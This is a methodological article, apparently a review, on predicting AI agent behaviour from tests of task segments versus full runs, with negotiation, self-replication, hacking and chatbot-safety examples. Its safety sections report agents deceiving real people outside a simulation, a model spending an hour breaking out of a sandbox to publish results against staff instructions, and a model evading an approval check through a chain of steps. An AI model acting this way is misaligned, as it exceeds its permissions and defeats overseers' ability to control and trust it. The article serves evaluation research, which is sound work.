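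Some of these broken promises may have been mistakes. The models often had trouble writing valid support orders, and the judge counted a failure to act as a broken promise, even if the model had meant to help but wrote an invalid order. Whether a promise was broken by mistake makes little difference for predicting what happens on the board, but it matters to a tester who wants to know whether the model is honest.

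Checking only the next orders can also miss a later betrayal. In autumn 1906 of one game, Kimi-K2, playing France, threatened Italy with war unless it withdrew two armies. Italy met every demand, but France invaded it in spring 1908. A phase test that ended in 1906 would have recorded a successful threat followed by peace.

Italy's player in that game was Devstral-Small, a weaker model. Against the stronger o3, Kimi-K2 gave up Constantinople for a ceasefire although it could have defended its position, and o3 later eliminated Kimi-K2. The researchers picked these two games as illustrations, so the games don't establish a general pattern, but they do suggest that testers should vary the opponent as well as the phase. In the persuasion experiment, every target was Mistral-Small.

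### Better orders and worse results

*SPIN-Bench* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) followed Diplomacy games to the end. It first tested each model's basic skill by having it play France against six passive neighbours, with no messages and a limit of 20 game years. It then had models compete with one another, with and without negotiation. The last two columns of this table show how many supply centres each model held at the end when it played Russia and three other models shared the remaining powers.

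| Model | Basic skill test | Without negotiation | With negotiation |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | Won in 7 years | 15 | 11 |
| o1 | Won in 10 years | 17 | 10 |
| GPT-4o | Won in 16 years | 15 | 17 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | No win, 16 centres | 16 | 16 |
| GPT-4-turbo | No win, 14 centres | 7 | 8 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | No win, 11 centres | 0 | 5 |

The basic skill test correctly identified the two weakest models, but it did not predict well how the other four would rank once they could negotiate. The two that had won fastest in the skill test then fell behind GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1.

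Yao and colleagues seem to have run only one game per condition, so any single result could be luck. The fall for o1 is more convincing because it happened in all four line-ups they tried. o1 dropped from 27 centres to 15 with two models in the game, from 20 to 10 with three, from 17 to 10 with four, and from 15 to 4 with five.

The record of o1's orders doesn't clearly support Yao and colleagues' suggestion that intense social interaction disrupts its planning. In the game shown in the table, o1 attacked 64 times without negotiation and succeeded 28 times (44%). With negotiation, it attacked 12 times and succeeded 10 times (83%). The success rate of its ordinary moves also rose, from 70% to 85%. A tester who scored orders by success rate, as the prompt experiment in *Democratizing Diplomacy* did, would have concluded that negotiation helped o1.

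Negotiating may have led o1 to make peace with players it needed to attack. In a separate game among six models, other players accepted 67% of its proposals, the highest rate, and its messages urged peace about nine times as often as conflict. Its rivals may also have used the talks to team up against it. The scores can't distinguish between these explanations.

*Democratizing Diplomacy* offers a similar explanation for the results of o3, a later OpenAI model. Without messages, o3 beat Kimi-K2 by 3.1 points on a score that combines survival, supply centres and early victory. With messages, it led by only 0.65 points, which could easily be chance. The researchers suspect that o3's good relations with its neighbours made it reluctant to take their territory. But they did not test whether the two leads differ, and with 20 games per model, the drop may be partly luck.

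### Tactics that go with winning

Another approach is to find which negotiating tactics are associated with success in complete games, then test whether AI agents use them. In *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy*, Li, Ng and colleagues (2025) used a language model to label eight tactics in about 4,000 games between people. The tactics included discussing specific moves, building rapport, apologising and reassuring.

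People who used any of the eight tactics tended to gain more supply centres that year. The correlations were weak, from 0.13 for sharing personal thoughts to 0.24 for discussing moves. Even the strongest accounts for about 6% of the variation in gains. Eventual winners also used more of these tactics than losers who held the same number of centres.

These results don't show that the tactics cause success. Players who wrote more used more of every tactic, and an attentive player might both write more and plan better. Li and colleagues adjusted for message length but could not adjust for how much thought a player put into the game.

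The part of the study on AI models is also a phase test. Three models each wrote one reply for each of 1,000 recorded phases of human games, and Li and colleagues compared their tactics with those of the human players. They then trained the models on 18,420 messages that people had sent in phases when they were gaining centres, and the models' style moved closer to the human one. Li and colleagues say they did not test whether the trained models win more often. Expecting them to do so means assuming that the tactics helped the people who used them and would also help a model whose moves may not match its words.

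### Knowing what the other side wants

Testers can also divide a negotiation by skill instead of by phase. For *Are LLMs Effective Negotiators?* (2024), Kwon, Weiss and colleagues built 35 tasks from recorded negotiations between people. In some, the model had to state facts, such as the most points a player could earn. In others, it had to classify a message, infer the partner's priorities or write the next reply. GPT-4 did best overall, and its accuracy on questions about the starting situation was 81%. Five experts rated its replies as nearly as coherent as people's but usually less strategic. They also noticed that models tended to accept unfair offers.

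As models saw more of a negotiation, they got better at inferring their partner's priorities but worse at stating their own, which the prompt had listed at the start. An agent might therefore state its goals correctly when tested early in a negotiation but bargain for the wrong things later.

Kwon and colleagues scored single answers rather than full negotiations, so they could not compare a model's skills with the deals it makes. In the same month, *How Well Can LLMs Negotiate?* (2024) criticized benchmarks built on fixed questions because the setting of a negotiation can change as it goes on.

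Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026), in *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, made the missing comparison for one skill. Two copies of Qwen3-235B negotiated ten terms of a car sale, including price and colour. In some negotiations, one or both sides received a ranked list of the other's priorities. Each side's score ran from 0, for a deal no better than walking away, to 1, for its ideal deal.

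When only the seller had the list of what the buyer cared about, the buyer's average result rose from 0.650 to 0.719 and the seller's fell from 0.446 to 0.402, even though that knowledge should help a seller get a higher price. The seller's loss is small enough to be due to chance, but the buyer's gain probably isn't. The share of negotiations that ended without a deal also rose, from 13% to 22%.

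The sellers used the list. Their written reasoning named the buyer's priorities, mostly correctly, and their offers moved towards what the buyer wanted, but they didn't ask for enough in return. The final price depended little on how much either side cared about price, and much more on the first price anyone mentioned. These sellers would have scored well on a test that asked them what the buyer wanted. Sobotka and colleagues found a similar gap between what models knew and how well they played.

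Cosentino and colleagues then required both agents to state, before each offer, what they would give up and what they wanted in return. Individual offers looked more strategic, but the deals were no more efficient. Among pairs who knew each other's priorities, the share of failed negotiations rose from 13% to 20%, though with samples of 100 the increase could be due to chance. With failures counted as 0, the buyer's average result fell from 0.63 to 0.56 and the seller's from 0.38 to 0.37. Someone grading only single offers would have chosen this version, which did no better, and perhaps worse, in complete negotiations.

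A seller's reluctance to concede can also mislead a tester, because the seller may be holding out for a bad price. In *LLM Rationalis?* (2025), GPT-4o-mini conceded more reluctantly as a seller than people did, yet its negotiations tended to end at $225,000, the lowest price the seller could accept. People settled near $230,000, the middle of the range. Model buyers also opened at $225,000.

*When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), a study of procurement, uses four outcomes that such comparisons could also measure in the complete negotiation: how often the agents agree, how many rounds they take, what share of the possible gains they achieve, and how much of it remains after the cost of delay. The last is easy to miss in phase tests. If the pump buyer takes two extra days in each of three phases to get slightly better terms, each phase may look like a success even though the manufacturer loses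 six days of production.

### When breaking a promise pays

The value of later dealings can reverse an agent's best choice in a phase. Suppose the pump buyer got a lower price by promising that the supplier could choose the delivery week. By the time the delivery talks begin, the supplier has bought the materials and would accept a fixed date rather than lose the sale. The contract is worth $10,000 to the manufacturer if the agent keeps its promise and $12,000 if it breaks the promise and insists on a date. In a test that ends when the contract is signed, an agent that cares only about money will break its promise.

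In the real job, the manufacturer will place one more order next year, worth $8,000 if the supplier still trusts the agent and $3,000 if the supplier demands guarantees first.

| Choice | This contract | Next order | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the promise | $10,000 | $8,000 | $18,000 |
| Break the promise | $12,000 | $3,000 | $15,000 |

Now the agent should keep its promise. If the next order is uncertain and has probability q, keeping the promise is better on average when

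10,000 + 8,000q > 12,000 + 3,000q

which is true when q is above 0.4.

The tester can correct the phase test without simulating next year by telling the agent that, after this contract, the manufacturer will gain another $8,000 if the agent has kept its promise and $3,000 if it hasn't. An agent that adds up the money will then compare $18,000 with $15,000 and keep its promise, as it would in the full run.

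The figures have to be right for the agent that will handle the next order. If that agent bargains softly with suppliers who trust it and would earn only $4,000 from them, keeping the promise is worth $14,000 in total and breaking it is worth $15,000. A tester who used the $8,000 from a better negotiator's results would wrongly predict that the agent will keep its promise.

The agent also has to use the figures, and to consider the next order in the full run without being told what it is worth. Four kinds of agent show why both conditions matter:

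| Agent | Phase alone | Phase with later values stated | Full run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adds up all the money and looks ahead | Breaks | Keeps | Keeps |
| Adds up the money it is told about but doesn't look ahead | Breaks | Keeps | Breaks |
| Ignores everything after the signature | Breaks | Breaks | Breaks |
| Always keeps its promises | Keeps | Keeps | Keeps |

Stating the values corrects the test for the first agent but spoils it for the second, because the tester has done the second agent's looking ahead. The third agent is possible too, since useful information in the prompt did not make the car sellers in Cosentino and colleagues' experiment bargain better.

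To tell the first two apart, the tester can give the agent only the facts it would have in the full run, such as that the manufacturer reorders every year, and let it work out how much the supplier's trust is worth. Where she puts those facts also matters. If the real instructions mention the yearly order once, 200 messages before the delivery talks, but the test prompt mentions it in the last line, the agent may keep a promise in the test that it would break in the full run.

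## Safety tests on parts of a task

Safety testers often test parts of a task because they can't responsibly run the whole. An AI model that copied itself across the internet, for example, could do lasting harm. Testers also need to learn both whether an agent can complete a dangerous task when told to and whether it will do something unwanted during ordinary work. An agent may be capable of great damage and never attempt it, or attempt it and fail, so testers can infer little about what an agent will do from what it can do, or the reverse.

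### The parts of self-replication

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, studies the first question with RepliBench, a benchmark of the abilities a model would need to copy itself to other computers and keep running there. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives results for 11 of the benchmark's 20 evaluations. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, and by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60% of the time.

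AISI still judged that models were unlikely to replicate themselves under real conditions. A model would have to complete several actions in sequence without anyone noticing, and the tests used simplified versions of those actions. The five best models did well at the early stages, such as obtaining money and computing power, but struggled to copy themselves onto the new computers and stay there.

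An average over the parts of a task can hide a part the model usually fails. If a model passes four stages 95%, 90%, 45% and 10% of the time, its average is 60%, but the product baseline, which multiplies the four rates, predicts that it will complete all four only 4% of the time. A model that passes every stage 60% of the time has the same average but a predicted success rate of 13%. If someone also has a 20% chance of catching the model at each stage, its predicted success rate falls from 13% to 5%, and the separate tests may not measure that chance of being caught.

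AISI therefore concludes that a model that can't perform all the component tasks probably can't replicate by itself, given certain assumptions about how replication would work, but it does not claim that a model that passes them all could do so.

### A simulated attack in 32 steps

For hacking, the institute can test something closer to the whole task, because it can build a simulated network to attack. In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported both kinds of test for a new Anthropic model. Claude Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on isolated expert-level challenges. It also attacked a simulated company network in a 32-step exercise that would take a person an estimated 20 hours. It completed all 32 steps in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps. Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model, averaged 16 steps and never completed the exercise.

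At a 73% success rate per step, an agent would complete all 32 steps about once in 24,000 attempts. That forecast fails because the steps of the exercise need not be as hard as the expert challenges and an agent in a full run can retry a step. With only one try at each step, the model would have needed a success rate of about 96% per step to finish three times in ten.

The average number of steps is also a poor guide to whether a model will finish the task. The seven unfinished attempts must have averaged about 18 steps, not much more than Opus 4.6 managed. Most of the newer model's lead comes from the three attempts that finished. However, 3 successes in 10 attempts are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from 7% to 65%.

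Even in the full run, the simulated network had no active defenders and setting off alarms carried no penalty, so AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended system. If each step had a 3% chance of alerting someone who would stop the attack, only 38% of otherwise successful attempts would survive all 32 steps, which would reduce three successes in ten attempts to about one.

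### When the parts understate an agent's ability

Failure on one part of a task shows that an agent can't do the whole task only if the agent has no way around that part. Suppose there are three ways past an obstacle, each of which works 30% of the time, and a tester tries only one. The tester reports a 30% success rate, but an agent that tries all three will get past about 66% of the time if the attempts are independent. Retries also raise the agent's chances, as in the example of the four repairs, though they help less against alert defenders.

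Models were still making progress in the 32-step exercise when they reached its limit of 100 million tokens, and AISI expected them to get further with more. That limit allowed about 3 million tokens per step, while the expert challenges allowed up to 50 million each. Because the full run had a tighter token budget than its parts, its results may understate what an attacker who used more tokens could do.

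A full run can also miss an ability that a test of one segment would reveal. Mythos Preview could not complete a second exercise, which involved industrial control systems. It got stuck earlier, in the ordinary computer network, so AISI did not conclude that it was bad at attacking industrial systems. The failure soon stopped being a guide to what the model could do, as AISI reported in May that a newer version had finished the second exercise in 3 of 10 attempts and the 32-step exercise in 6 of 10.

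### Unsanctioned actions in 122 runs

The second question, what an agent will do without being asked, came up by accident in July 2026. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs in which seven models attacked simulated networks. The institute had switched off some of the developers' safety filters and given the agents internet access so that they could download tools. In 10 of the runs (8.2%), agents took actions directed at real people and organisations outside the simulation, including attempts to deceive them. The institute counted 19 such actions and found no evidence of real-world harm.

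The 8.2% combines very different models:

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | 43 | 9 (21%) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 35 | 1 (3%) |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 |

Even the zero result is compatible with a true rate of up to about 7%. The runs were also not independent. Most of the actions belonged to one sustained effort by a single agent, and later agents found and used material that an earlier one had left online. Resetting everything between runs would stop earlier runs from influencing later ones, but that influence may be present where the agents eventually work.

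AISI names several likely causes, including the difficulty of the task and a faulty prompt that, in some runs, led the agent to believe it could not succeed within the rules. But other agents that had the instructions they needed behaved the same way. According to OpenAI (2026), the prompt listed which systems were in and out of scope but did not explain how the agents could use the internet. These were hacking exercises with reduced safeguards, so the 8.2% is not an estimate of how often agents misbehave in ordinary work.

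The institute later based a test on the incidents, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports the results. The agent faces a difficult hacking task on which earlier attempts have failed, and internet access appears to be open by accident. Other language models simulate everything the agent interacts with. GPT-6 Astra took malicious actions outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs (12%) when the instructions did not mention internet access. The model did so in 2 of 500 runs (0.4%) when the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly.

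The change in instructions made a thirtyfold difference. A tester who writes clearer rules than the agent will have in its real job may see almost none of the behaviour she is looking for. She also has to let the test run long enough. Astra often asked the user for permission (81%) but sometimes went ahead after receiving only automated replies (27%). If the test had ended when Astra asked, its behaviour would have been counted as cautious. It is uncertain how well any of these rates carry over to real systems, because Astra often considered that its surroundings might be simulated.

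### A model that kept trying

A model also took unwanted actions while doing research. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes this model, which was built to work alone for very long periods. When staff began using it, it did things that the company's existing tests had not revealed.

In one case, staff had told the model to share its results only inside the company, but the benchmark it was working on came with instructions to publish them. The model followed the benchmark's instructions. When a sandbox (an isolated environment meant to limit what an agent can reach) blocked it, the model spent an hour finding a weakness in the sandbox. Earlier models had given up at that point, so their good behaviour was partly due to a lack of persistence.

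In another case, the model got around a security check through a series of steps. OpenAI observes that each step in such a series can look acceptable even though nobody would approve the result. Suppose the pump buyer needs a manager's approval for any order above $10,000, and it places five orders of $9,000 instead of one of $45,000. A tester who shows it one order at a time will find nothing wrong, no matter how many orders she checks.

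OpenAI also found that its models became worse at remembering instructions during long runs, and that training them to remember helped them stay within bounds for longer. If a test of one segment starts by restating the rules, it will hide this problem, just as reminding the pump buyer of the yearly order late in the task could make it keep its promise.

OpenAI suspended use of the model, built new tests from the incidents and added a monitor that follows the whole run. To check the new safeguards, staff replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more than before, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low in severity. It gives no counts, and it notes that a replay does not always lead to the same action, partly because of chance and partly because staff could not reconstruct the situations perfectly. A replay without misbehavior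 is therefore weak evidence that a safeguard works, unless the tester also knows how often the model misbehaves in replays without the safeguard.

### How often short tests would miss such actions

A short test can miss an unwanted action because it never presents the obstacle that provokes it, or because it ends too soon:

chance that one test shows the action = chance that the test contains the obstacle × chance that the agent would eventually take the action × share of such actions that happen before the test ends

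If this chance is p, n independent tests all miss the action with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Suppose that every full run contains the obstacle and that 8.2% of full runs show the action, as in the institute's exercise. The other assumptions in this table are invented.

| Test | Chance that one test shows the action | Chance that 20 tests all miss it |
|---|---|---|
| Full run | 8.2% | 18% |
| Short test that ends before three quarters of the actions | 2.0% | 66% |
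| The same short test, with the obstacle in only one test in ten | 0.2% | 96% |
| Short test that ends before any of the actions | 0% | 100% |

Twenty full runs would probably reveal the problem, and about 35 would reveal it with 95% probability, but twenty short tests would probably miss it. In the last row, more repetitions don't help. If an agent needs an hour to get past a barrier, the action won't appear in even a thousand 30-minute tests. After 300 clean tests, a tester can conclude that the action probably occurs in fewer than 1% of tests of that kind and length, but she has learned nothing about the second half-hour.

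### Starting at the obstacle

Short tests do better when the obstacle is rare, like the bribe that one supplier in 200 offers. If the pump buyer accepts such a bribe 20% of the time, a tester would need about 3,000 full runs to have a 95% chance of seeing it accept one. She would need 14 runs if she started the agent at the offer.

OpenAI used this approach on GPT-6 Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. One test begins just after a second model that reviews risky commands has blocked an action. Sol tried to get around the block in 5% of runs, and Astra never did. Another test begins after the agent has met a barrier in its environment, such as an access-denied message. Sol looked for a way around the barrier in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%. Most of these situations were low-stakes, and the tests ran without the company's other safeguards. Still, the gap between Sol's 5% and 64% suggests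 that its reaction to one obstacle is a poor predictor of its reaction to another.

A third test gives the agent extremely difficult hacking problems and plants an easier but forbidden target nearby. Sol mounted a substantial attack on the forbidden target in 55.4% of runs, while Astra made no attempt. Yet Astra crossed a boundary in 12% of the institute's simulated runs, which also involved hard hacking tasks and tempting ways around them. OpenAI warns that Astra's result on the planted-target test doesn't establish that it would respect every boundary in real settings.

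Short tests can also draw on real work. OpenAI took 54,218 tasks that its employees had given to coding agents, kept each conversation up to the last turn, and had each model produce that turn again with simulated tool responses. A monitor flagged serious unwanted behaviour in 34 of Astra's turns (0.063%) and 73 of Sol's (0.135%). This difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. A test with 1,000 tasks would probably have produced about one flag per model, too few to tell the models apart.

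This method is better suited to comparisons than to absolute measurements. The earlier turns came from a mix of models, so the test can miss a course of action that Astra would have begun several turns before. The simulation was also imperfect. A judge model compared each of Astra's new turns with the original and mistook the new one for the original 42.6% of the time, while a judge that could not tell them apart would do so 50% of the time. OpenAI therefore treats the results as a sign of risk inside the company rather than a direct measure of how Astra will behave for customers.

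### Safeguards in long chats

A chatbot can also behave safely early in a conversation but unsafely later. OpenAI acknowledged in *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025) that ChatGPT's safeguards worked more reliably in short exchanges and could weaken in long ones. ChatGPT may correctly direct a person to a crisis line when they first mention suicidal intent, but after many more messages it might give an answer that violates its safeguards, which a test of only the first reply would miss.

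The company published no failure rates with that statement. Long chats would contain more failures even if the safeguards never weakened, because they contain more replies. To find out whether the safeguards weaken, a tester has to make the same request early and late in a conversation and compare the replies.

Two months later, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) described a new set of long, difficult conversations, based on real situations and selected because they were likely to cause failures. OpenAI estimated that its latest models remained more than 95% reliable on them. Selecting such cases is useful because the relevant conversations are rare. OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of users in a given week had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, so a random sample of 1,000 users would include one or two. But the failure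 rate on cases chosen for their difficulty doesn't measure how often users experience failures.

By May 2026, OpenAI was also testing whether a model detects danger that no single message reveals. A request may look harmless on its own but dangerous in light of something the person said earlier, sometimes in a different chat. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) reports that safe responses in long single conversations improved by 50% in cases involving suicide and self-harm and by 16% in cases involving harm to others. These figures are hard to interpret without the starting rates, because a rise from 40% to 60% and a rise from 60% to 90% are both increases of 50%.

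To address risks that span several chats, OpenAI gives the model short notes on earlier conversations that are relevant to a serious safety concern. A test in a new chat therefore has to include those notes.

In a fixed conversation, the user's next message stays the same whatever the model says. The tests that OpenAI reported for Astra in September 2026 use a simulated user who reacts to each reply, so a poor answer early on can make the rest of the conversation worse. They also check every reply, while the company's standard tests check only the last. Astra did better than Sol on mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm.

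The score is the share of replies that comply with the company's policies, so it doesn't show how many conversations include an unsafe reply. If 99% of replies are safe, each conversation has 50 replies, and failures are independent, 39% of conversations would include at least one unsafe reply. If the failures were concentrated in as few conversations as possible, only 1% of conversations would be affected, but every reply in them would be unsafe.

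## How to design a segment test and check it against full runs

In July 2026, Peng and colleagues proposed a procedure for checking segment tests against full runs. The tester decides what to predict, divides the task into stages, sets the checkpoints and chooses a formula for combining the results. She writes the prediction down before running any complete attempts. If the prediction is wrong, she changes one factor at a time to find out why. In their review, they found no study that had carried out the whole procedure, but several have carried out parts of it, and those studies' results show how much each choice matters.

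### Deciding what to predict

The manufacturer may want to predict how often its pump-buying agent succeeds, what the agent chooses or how it ranks among other agents. To predict a success rate, the manufacturer has to specify how many attempts the agent gets. If an agent succeeds in 40% of negotiations and the attempts are independent, it will get at least one acceptable contract from three suppliers 78% of the time.

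Whether a prediction holds can depend on the definition of success. In *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities*, Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues (2024) multiplied the success rates of a task's stages to predict the success rate of full runs. They compared these predictions with full runs on ten tasks, using the older models GPT-4o and GPT-3.5-turbo, and ran each whole task and each stage 100 times. When a full run counted as a success only if the agent submitted the right answer to every stage in order, the observed rate fell outside the prediction's 97.5% interval on one task. When only the final answer counted, it fell outside on seven, and the predictions were too low. They explain that a fixed sequence of stages covers only some of the ways to reach the right answer.

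### Dividing the task by conditions

Each stage should end when a checkable condition is met. The pump buyer's first stage, for example, could end when the supplier has confirmed a specification that includes the seal material. "The first ten e-mails" is a poor stage, because one agent may have finished the specification after four e-mails and another may still be working on it after twenty.

Peng and colleagues also want testers to report how many stages a task has and how many are in its longest chain of dependent stages. Renaming a hundred unrelated variables is a lot of work, but one mistake leaves the other 99 names intact. Changing a database and then the three layers of software that rely on it involves only four stages, but a mistake in an early stage can ruin the rest.

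A condition can be easy to check and still miss something the next stage needs. In *Foresight Residual RL for Long-Horizon Robot Manipulation with Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), a robot has to grasp a wrench, fit it onto a screw and turn it. The researchers tested each stage from a state that an expert program had prepared, then tested the whole task. They compared two control programs, only one of which was trained with an additional reward based on a "foresight predictor".

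| Test | Without the foresight reward | With the foresight reward |
|---|---|---|
| Grasp | 98.4% | 95.7% |
| Insert | 92.2% | 91.4% |
| Rotate | 99.2% | 99.8% |
| Whole task, predicted by multiplying | 90.0% | 87.3% |
| Whole task, observed | 54.5% | 85.6% |

The program that did much worse on the whole task scored slightly better on the stage tests. Most of its loss came between the first two stages. It grasped the wrench and then fitted it onto the screw 55.5% of the time, compared with a predicted 90.7%. Many of its grasps probably passed the check but held the wrench at an angle that made the next stage difficult. A tester can tighten the condition for a good grasp or start the next stage from the robot's own grasps.

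### Fixing the checkpoints

Convenient checkpoints tend to make a stage easier than it is in a full run:

| Part of the checkpoint | Convenient choice | Effect on the test | Closer to a full run |
|---|---|---|---|
| State | Reference solution | Removes the flaws and peculiarities of the agent's own work | A random sample of the agent's own results |
| History | Empty | Removes old mistakes, but also useful evidence | The record the agent's harness would keep |
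| Information | The goal of the stage | Does some of the agent's planning | The original instructions only |
| Budget | A fresh allowance for every stage | Pays for extra effort and retries | What the agent has left in full runs |

A reference solution can also put the agent in situations it wouldn't reach on its own. The pump buyer, for example, orders fewer, better pumps and never faces the price talks the tester prepared. Højmark and colleagues avoided this problem by starting each stage from a random sample of the agent's own successful attempts at the previous stage. *NorthCUA Technical Report* (2026) describes a similar method for producing training examples. When an attempt passes a stage, the system saves the workspace and the agent's notes on what it has done, what it has learned and what remains. After the last stage, the system runs the original check for the whole task again,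 because later work can undo earlier successes.

Naming the stage's goal can help the agent even when everything else stays the same. A pump buyer given the goal "Agree on a price below $50 a pump" can tell that the specification is finished and that price comes next. In a full run, it would have to work that out for itself. Agents in *HealthAdminBench* (2026), a set of administrative tasks on healthcare websites, completed more subtasks when the prompt included guidance on using the sites. Peng and colleagues recommend testing each stage both with its own goal and with only the goal of the whole task. The difference between the two results shows how much naming the stage's goal helps the agent.

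The token budget also has a large effect. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that raising the limit from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance on software tasks by about 25%. Agents also need more tokens for tasks that would take a person longer, so a limit that is ample for one stage can be too low for the whole task. Peng and colleagues suggest running the stage tests twice where possible, once with an equal budget for each stage and once with a total budget that matches the full run.

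### Choosing a formula and writing the prediction down

If every run has to go through the same stages in the same order, the tester can use the product baseline. If she takes the checkpoints from separate reference solutions, she must also assume that a single run could reach all of them.

Multiplying the success rates of the parts fails to predict success on the whole task when an agent can go back and repair its work. *Imaging-101* (2026), a benchmark on scientific imaging software, tested Claude Opus 4.6 on planning a program, on writing its parts and on the complete task. In 22 tasks, the model got both the plan and the parts wrong when tested on them separately. It completed three of those tasks, although a formula that requires every part to succeed would have predicted none.

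For such cases, Peng and colleagues propose a checkpoint simulator, which models how the agent moves between stages. Suppose the pump buyer completes the specification 90% of the time. In the price phase, it agrees on a good price 80% of the time, returns to the specification 10% of the time and fails 10% of the time. If each return is like starting afresh, its chance x of eventually agreeing on a price is:

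x = 0.9 × (0.8 + 0.1x)

This gives x = 79%. If the agent then gets good delivery terms 85% of the time, it should succeed in 67% of full runs. Simple multiplication leaves out the returns and gives 61%.

The tester should write down her prediction before she sees the full runs, because afterwards she could keep adjusting the stages until the numbers matched. She also has to decide in advance which runs to exclude, such as those where a server crashed, and what to do if an agent never passes a stage. If it fails a stage in all 50 trials, the predicted success rate for the whole task is zero, although its true rate of passing that stage could be as high as about 6%.

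### A worked example

Suppose the pump buyer passes the specification phase 90% of the time, the price phase 80% and the delivery phase 85%, with 50 trials of each. Multiplying these rates gives a product baseline of 61.2% success. The tester then runs 50 complete negotiations, and the buyer succeeds in 40% of them. The horizon residual is ln(0.612 ÷ 0.40), or 0.43.

To see how far chance could have moved this number, she needs its variance. A success rate q measured in m independent trials has a variance of q(1 − q) ÷ m. A small change in q changes ln q by about 1/q times as much, so the variance of ln q is about 1/q² times as large, which comes to (1 − q) ÷ (mq). The residual is the sum of the logarithms of the three stage rates minus the logarithm of the full-run rate. If the four estimates are independent, their variances add:

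variance of the residual ≈ sum over stages of (1 − q) ÷ (mq) + (1 − P) ÷ (nP)

Here P is the success rate in n full runs. The numbers of successes are mq and nP, so each term is the failure rate divided by the number of successes.

| Test | Success rate | Successes in 50 trials | Contribution to the variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specification | 90% | 45 | 0.10 ÷ 45 = 0.002 |
| Price | 80% | 40 | 0.20 ÷ 40 = 0.005 |
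| Delivery | 85% | 42.5 | 0.15 ÷ 42.5 = 0.004 |
| Full runs | 40% | 20 | 0.60 ÷ 20 = 0.030 |

A real test would produce 42 or 43 successes, but 85% keeps the example simple. The variance is about 0.041, and its square root, the standard error, is about 0.20. The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors each way, from about 0.03 to 0.82. The success rate predicted from the stage tests is therefore somewhere between 1.03 and 2.27 times the true rate, so there is probably a gap, but it could be trivial or very large.

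The full runs account for about 74% of the variance, so adding more of them helps most. If a stage test costs a third as much as a full run, 50 more full runs would reduce the standard error from 0.20 to 0.16, while spending the same money on 150 more stage tests would reduce it only to 0.19. Reducing the standard error to 0.10 would take about 200 trials of each stage and 200 full runs.

The formula also assumes that the trials are independent. Suppose the tester used only ten different pump orders and ran each five times. If the agent always or never succeeds on a given order, as METR's agents did on most tasks, the 50 runs contain no more information than ten. If every test were grouped this way, the standard error would be about 0.45, and the interval would easily include zero.

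Using the same orders for the stage tests and the full runs correlates the predicted and observed rates. Algebraically, this correlation should make the formula overstate the uncertainty, although Peng and colleagues say it makes the formula understate it. A set of easy orders raises both rates, and some of this shared effect cancels when the tester subtracts one logarithm from the other. The formula can still understate the uncertainty if runs are grouped or if the same orders are easy at every stage.

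Peng and colleagues recommend a bootstrap over complete tasks, which accounts for all of these links. A computer draws ten orders at random from the ten, allowing repeats, and recalculates the residual from all the drawn orders' stage tests and full runs. It repeats this thousands of times, and the middle 95% of the results gives the interval.

### Finding out why the prediction failed

The tester can first look for the stage where the loss appears. If 45 of the 50 full runs produce a good specification, 25 of those reach a good price, and 20 of those also get good delivery terms, then most of the loss appears at the price stage.

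| Stage | Success from the checkpoint | Success in full runs that reached it | Contribution to the residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specification | 90% | 45 of 50 (90%) | 0 |
| Price | 80% | 25 of 45 (56%) | 0.36 |
| Delivery | 85% | 20 of 25 (80%) | 0.06 |

An evaluator scoring one stage of a task has to leave out the runs that never reached it. In *Beyond End-to-End Success* (2026), a study of agents on security tasks, Gemini 2.5 Flash looked bad at reusing earlier results because it mostly failed before it had any to reuse.

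The loss appears in the price phase, but its cause may be older. To find it, the tester can move from the clean checkpoint towards the conditions of the full run one step at a time. The success rates here are invented:

| Specification | E-mails the agent sees | Budget | Success in the price phase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | None | Fresh | 80% |
| Agent's own | None | Fresh | 60% |
| Agent's own | Agent's own | Fresh | 58% |
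| Agent's own | Agent's own | What was left | 56% |

Most of the loss appears when the agent works from its own specification. With 50 trials in each row, the 95% interval for that 20-point drop runs from about 2 to 38 points, and the 2-point drops could easily be due to chance. The order of the changes may also matter, because a small budget might do no harm when the specification is sound but a lot when the agent has to repair it.

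In *SWE-Residual*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) give a good example of changing only the starting state. They collected 198 attempts at software and computer tasks that other agents had submitted as complete but that still failed hidden tests. Five newer models attempted the same tasks from a clean start and from this flawed work, with the same instructions, tests and budget, and were not told that the work was flawed. On the coding tasks, success rates were 20.6 to 53.5 percentage points lower when models started from the flawed work, although half of these starting states already passed at least 98.4% of the tests. In most failed runs, exactly the same tests failed at the end as at the start.

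Clean starts also ranked some models in the wrong order for work that begins from a flawed state. GLM-5.3-Flash beat Qwen-3.8-Flash from clean starts, 68.9% to 51.1%, but lost from flawed ones, 15.4% to 30.6%. The flawed-start scores show how rarely each model repairs a failed stage, which a tester needs to know when her formula allows for repairs. They don't predict ordinary full runs, because every inherited state was flawed and came from another agent.

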